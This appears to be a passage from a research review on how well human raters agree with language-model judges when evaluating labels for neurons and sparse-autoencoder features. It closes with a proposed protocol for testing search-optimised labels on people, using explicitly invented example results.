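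The winning method, Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations, picks words from a fixed list so that SigLIP's predictions match the neuron's activations. The same model was also the automatic judge, so this is a rare case in which people evaluated labels that a search had fitted to a judge, and the results are mixed. On the ResNet, the method led CLIP-Dissect by 27% according to SigLIP and by 24% according to people. On the ViT, it led by 61% according to SigLIP but only 9% according to people, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

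The ViT result is weak evidence that part of the method's advantage came from suiting SigLIP. The standard errors of the human scores are around 0.013, so a moderate real lead could have gone unnoticed, and workers' mistakes lower the correlation more for rare concepts than for common ones. The method also has a real advantage in fitting the whole range of activations, and a search through ordinary words is unlikely to find anything strange.

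Workers agreed with each other only a little more than chance. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when all raters agree, was 0.27 for the ResNet labels and 0.19 for the ViT labels. On an easier validation set, kappa was 0.40 for workers and 0.77 for three of the researchers. Careful raters may therefore help more than additional ones, particularly for labels with qualifications.

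On that validation set, SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than the human study. But the set used clear image categories that SigLIP recognises well, such as lizards. The result doesn't show how SigLIP would handle a label that people and models interpret differently.

### High agreement and a lower correlation

The most striking agreement figure for language models comes from *C2R*, where three annotators matched GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of predictions. Each annotator saw the 15 active passages that the explainer had seen, wrote a one-sentence label, and used that label rather than the model's to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Each did this for 30 features, making 450 predictions. The study therefore compares what people and models conclude from the same evidence, but does not test whether people can use the model's labels.

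The correlation of 0.74 is between the scores features get from a person and the scores they get from the model. A feature's score is the share of passages that the person or model predicts correctly. The three annotators' correlations were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, although each annotator matched the model on about 97% of predictions.

A small example with ten features and 15 passages per feature shows how this can happen. On one difficult feature, the person and the model make the same three mistakes. The person alone makes one mistake on each of two other features, and the model alone makes one on each of another two. All their other answers are right.

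| Features | Person's mistakes per feature | Model's mistakes per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

They agree on 146 of 150 predictions (97.3%). The correlation between their scores is 0.76, but only because of the difficult feature. If both had got that feature right, agreement would still be 97.3%, but the correlation would be −0.25. When most scores are close to perfect, a single mistake is enough to change a feature's rank. High agreement on predictions is therefore weak evidence about which of two good labels is better, which is what an optimiser has to decide.

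The judge's average score was about 0.92 on the two kinds of SAE that the annotators worked on, so it was wrong on about 8% of passages. If its error rate was the same for these 30 features, the annotators must have shared about two thirds of its mistakes, because they disagreed with it on only 2.7% of passages. A likely reason is that the active passages gave the judge and the annotators the same incomplete picture of the feature.

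*RouterInterp* is a more relevant test because its raters used labels written by a model. Two people and the judge answered the 150 items without seeing each other's answers. The items covered 25 of the sub-networks called experts.

| | Share of answers that matched | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 0.807 | 0.487 |
| Person and model | 0.857 | 0.602 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

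$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ the share expected if each rater kept the same proportion of yes answers but gave them at random. The figures for the two people imply that $p_e$ was about 0.62, so much of their 81% agreement could have been luck. The gap between the two rows is not statistically significant.

This supports using the model in place of a second rater on labels like these. The published comparison covers only agreement, not how often the people were right about the experts. Each label also combined up to 45 features, so the labels were long, and people may have applied them less consistently than the model for that reason alone. In the test's favour, the number of marked tokens followed the same distribution in active and inactive passages, so it could not reveal the answer, whereas it did in the data that Chen examined.

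### Recognising a feature without a label

When people can't predict a feature from its label, the problem may be the label or the feature itself. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested features without labels by adapting the intruder task from topic models. An evaluator sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to find the intruder. Four passages activate the feature, while the intruder activates some other feature but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four passages, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder.

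Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On passages from the top of the activation range, they were right 78% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Their results had a rank correlation of 0.83 with Claude Sonnet 3.5's, higher than the correlations Paulo and colleagues had found between human grades and label scores.

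People mostly did better than Claude. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that the model wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for a person to notice. But the two raters had designed the task and saw only about 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features. With ten sets, a feature's measured accuracy could easily be 15 points off.

The task would be useful alongside a test of labels. If people find the intruders for a feature but can't predict its activations from the label, the label is probably at fault. If they can't find the intruders either, there may be no better label, or a better one may have to describe the feature's effect on the output. A judge gave low scores to the labels written by Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts, who could have used the task to see which features had a clear pattern.

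*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) separates the possible faults differently, using four measures of how well a label and a feature match.

| Measure | What it tests | A case that would score low |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written from the label activates the feature | A label too vague to write from |
| Responsiveness | Whether existing passages that fit the label activate the feature more than others do | "The word stop", for a feature that needs "don't stop" |
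| Purity | Whether the feature's strong activations occur only on passages that fit the label | "Days of the week", for a neuron that also fires on company names |
| Faithfulness | Whether amplifying the feature makes the model write about what the label names | A label for the input of a feature with an unrelated effect |

A single score can hide these differences. A label with low purity may correctly describe one of a neuron's several roles, and a reader can still use it if someone adds the others. However, a language model writes the test text and classifies which passages fit the label, so all four measures could fail to detect when the model misinterprets a label.

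### What people did in each study

Papers often cite human validation without distinguishing between the very different tasks people have done. The table groups the main studies by task and notes whether a judge's score had influenced the labels beforehand.

| What people did | Studies | Influence of the judge's score on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Applied a given label to new items | *RouterInterp*; *Beyond Top Activations* | None in the first; one of five methods in the second fitted its labels to the judge |
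| Wrote a label, then predicted from it | *C2R*; *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | None, since the labels were their own |
| Rated labels | Paulo and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; Gur-Arieh and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Only Liu and colleagues' agent revised its labels against a judge |
| Chose between labels | Bills and colleagues | Little |
| Wrote labels for a model to score | Choi and colleagues; Parkhamchuk and Payne | Choi and colleagues' expert revised labels to raise the score |
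| Found an intruder, with no label | Paulo and Belrose | No labels |

None of these studies asked people to predict activations from labels chosen by a long search for high judge scores. Two come fairly close. Liu and colleagues' agent revised its labels using a judge, but people only rated how plausible the labels were. In the image study, workers applied labels that a search had fitted to SigLIP, but the search could choose only ordinary words. Choi and colleagues tested their highest-scoring labels only on model judges.

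Singh and colleagues had people rate texts produced by a search through tokens, but the texts were visibly garbled task prompts, not fluent labels.

Agreement on ordinary labels can't fill this gap, because a validation study and a search sample labels differently. Suppose the judge and people read 1 label in 100 differently, in a way that raises the judge's score. A study of 30 randomly chosen labels would include no such label 74% of the time, and would then find excellent agreement. A search through 100 candidates for one feature would include at least one 63% of the time, and would tend to select it. The study's result would be correct for the labels it examined, but it would be weak evidence about the labels that searches select.

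### How to test optimised labels on people

A direct test would give people an ordinary label and an optimised label for the same feature, and measure how much the optimisation helped them. Existing studies provide most of what this test needs.

1. Choose about 40 features at random, without removing the ones that are hard to label. For each, keep the explainer's first label and the label that won the search. Add a control by giving the feature a label written for a different feature.

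2. Collect fresh passages that neither the explainer nor the search has used. For each feature, take 12 active passages from across its activation range, so that weak activations count too.

3. Add 12 inactive passages, of which at least eight are near misses. Some should contain the words on which the feature usually fires, in settings where it doesn't fire. Others should fit one of the two labels without activating the feature, with equal numbers for each label so that neither has an advantage.

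4. Remove cues from the layout. If tokens have marks, copy the positions from active passages to inactive ones, as Chen suggests, and shuffle the order.

5. Recruit raters who had no part in writing the labels, and don't tell them which kind of label they have. Each rater should see a given feature with only one of its labels, since a person who has read the clear label will find the obscure one easier. Three raters per label would allow an estimate of how far people agree.

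6. Ask for predictions before opinions. The rater reads the label and says which passages activate the feature, with no examples to help. Ratings of clarity can come afterwards, when they can no longer affect the predictions.

7. Give exactly the same items to the judge used in the search and to a second judge from another developer.

This comes to 8,640 human answers, which would cost about $35 at the rate for images. Reading a passage takes longer than looking at an image, but even at ten times that rate the study would cost less than many of the automatic pipelines it would check.

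The analysis should report near misses and random passages separately, because averaging them can hide that a label is too broad. It should also compare gains as well as scores, for the reason these invented results illustrate. Balanced accuracy is calculated on the near misses.

| Who predicted | First label | Optimised label | Another feature's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge used in the search | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
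| Second judge | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

People and judges score about the same on the first labels, and the control confirms that all of them were using the labels. Two thirds of the 0.15 gain from optimisation remains with the second judge, but only 0.02 remains with people. If the gain varied between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 40 features would have a standard error of about 0.024, so the human gain would be indistinguishable from zero but clearly smaller than 0.15. A result like this would mean that the search had mostly found wording that suits models, even though the second judge's scores alone would suggest that the new labels are better. If people had gained 0.12 instead, the higher score would have been a fair sign of a more useful label, at least for a search of that length.
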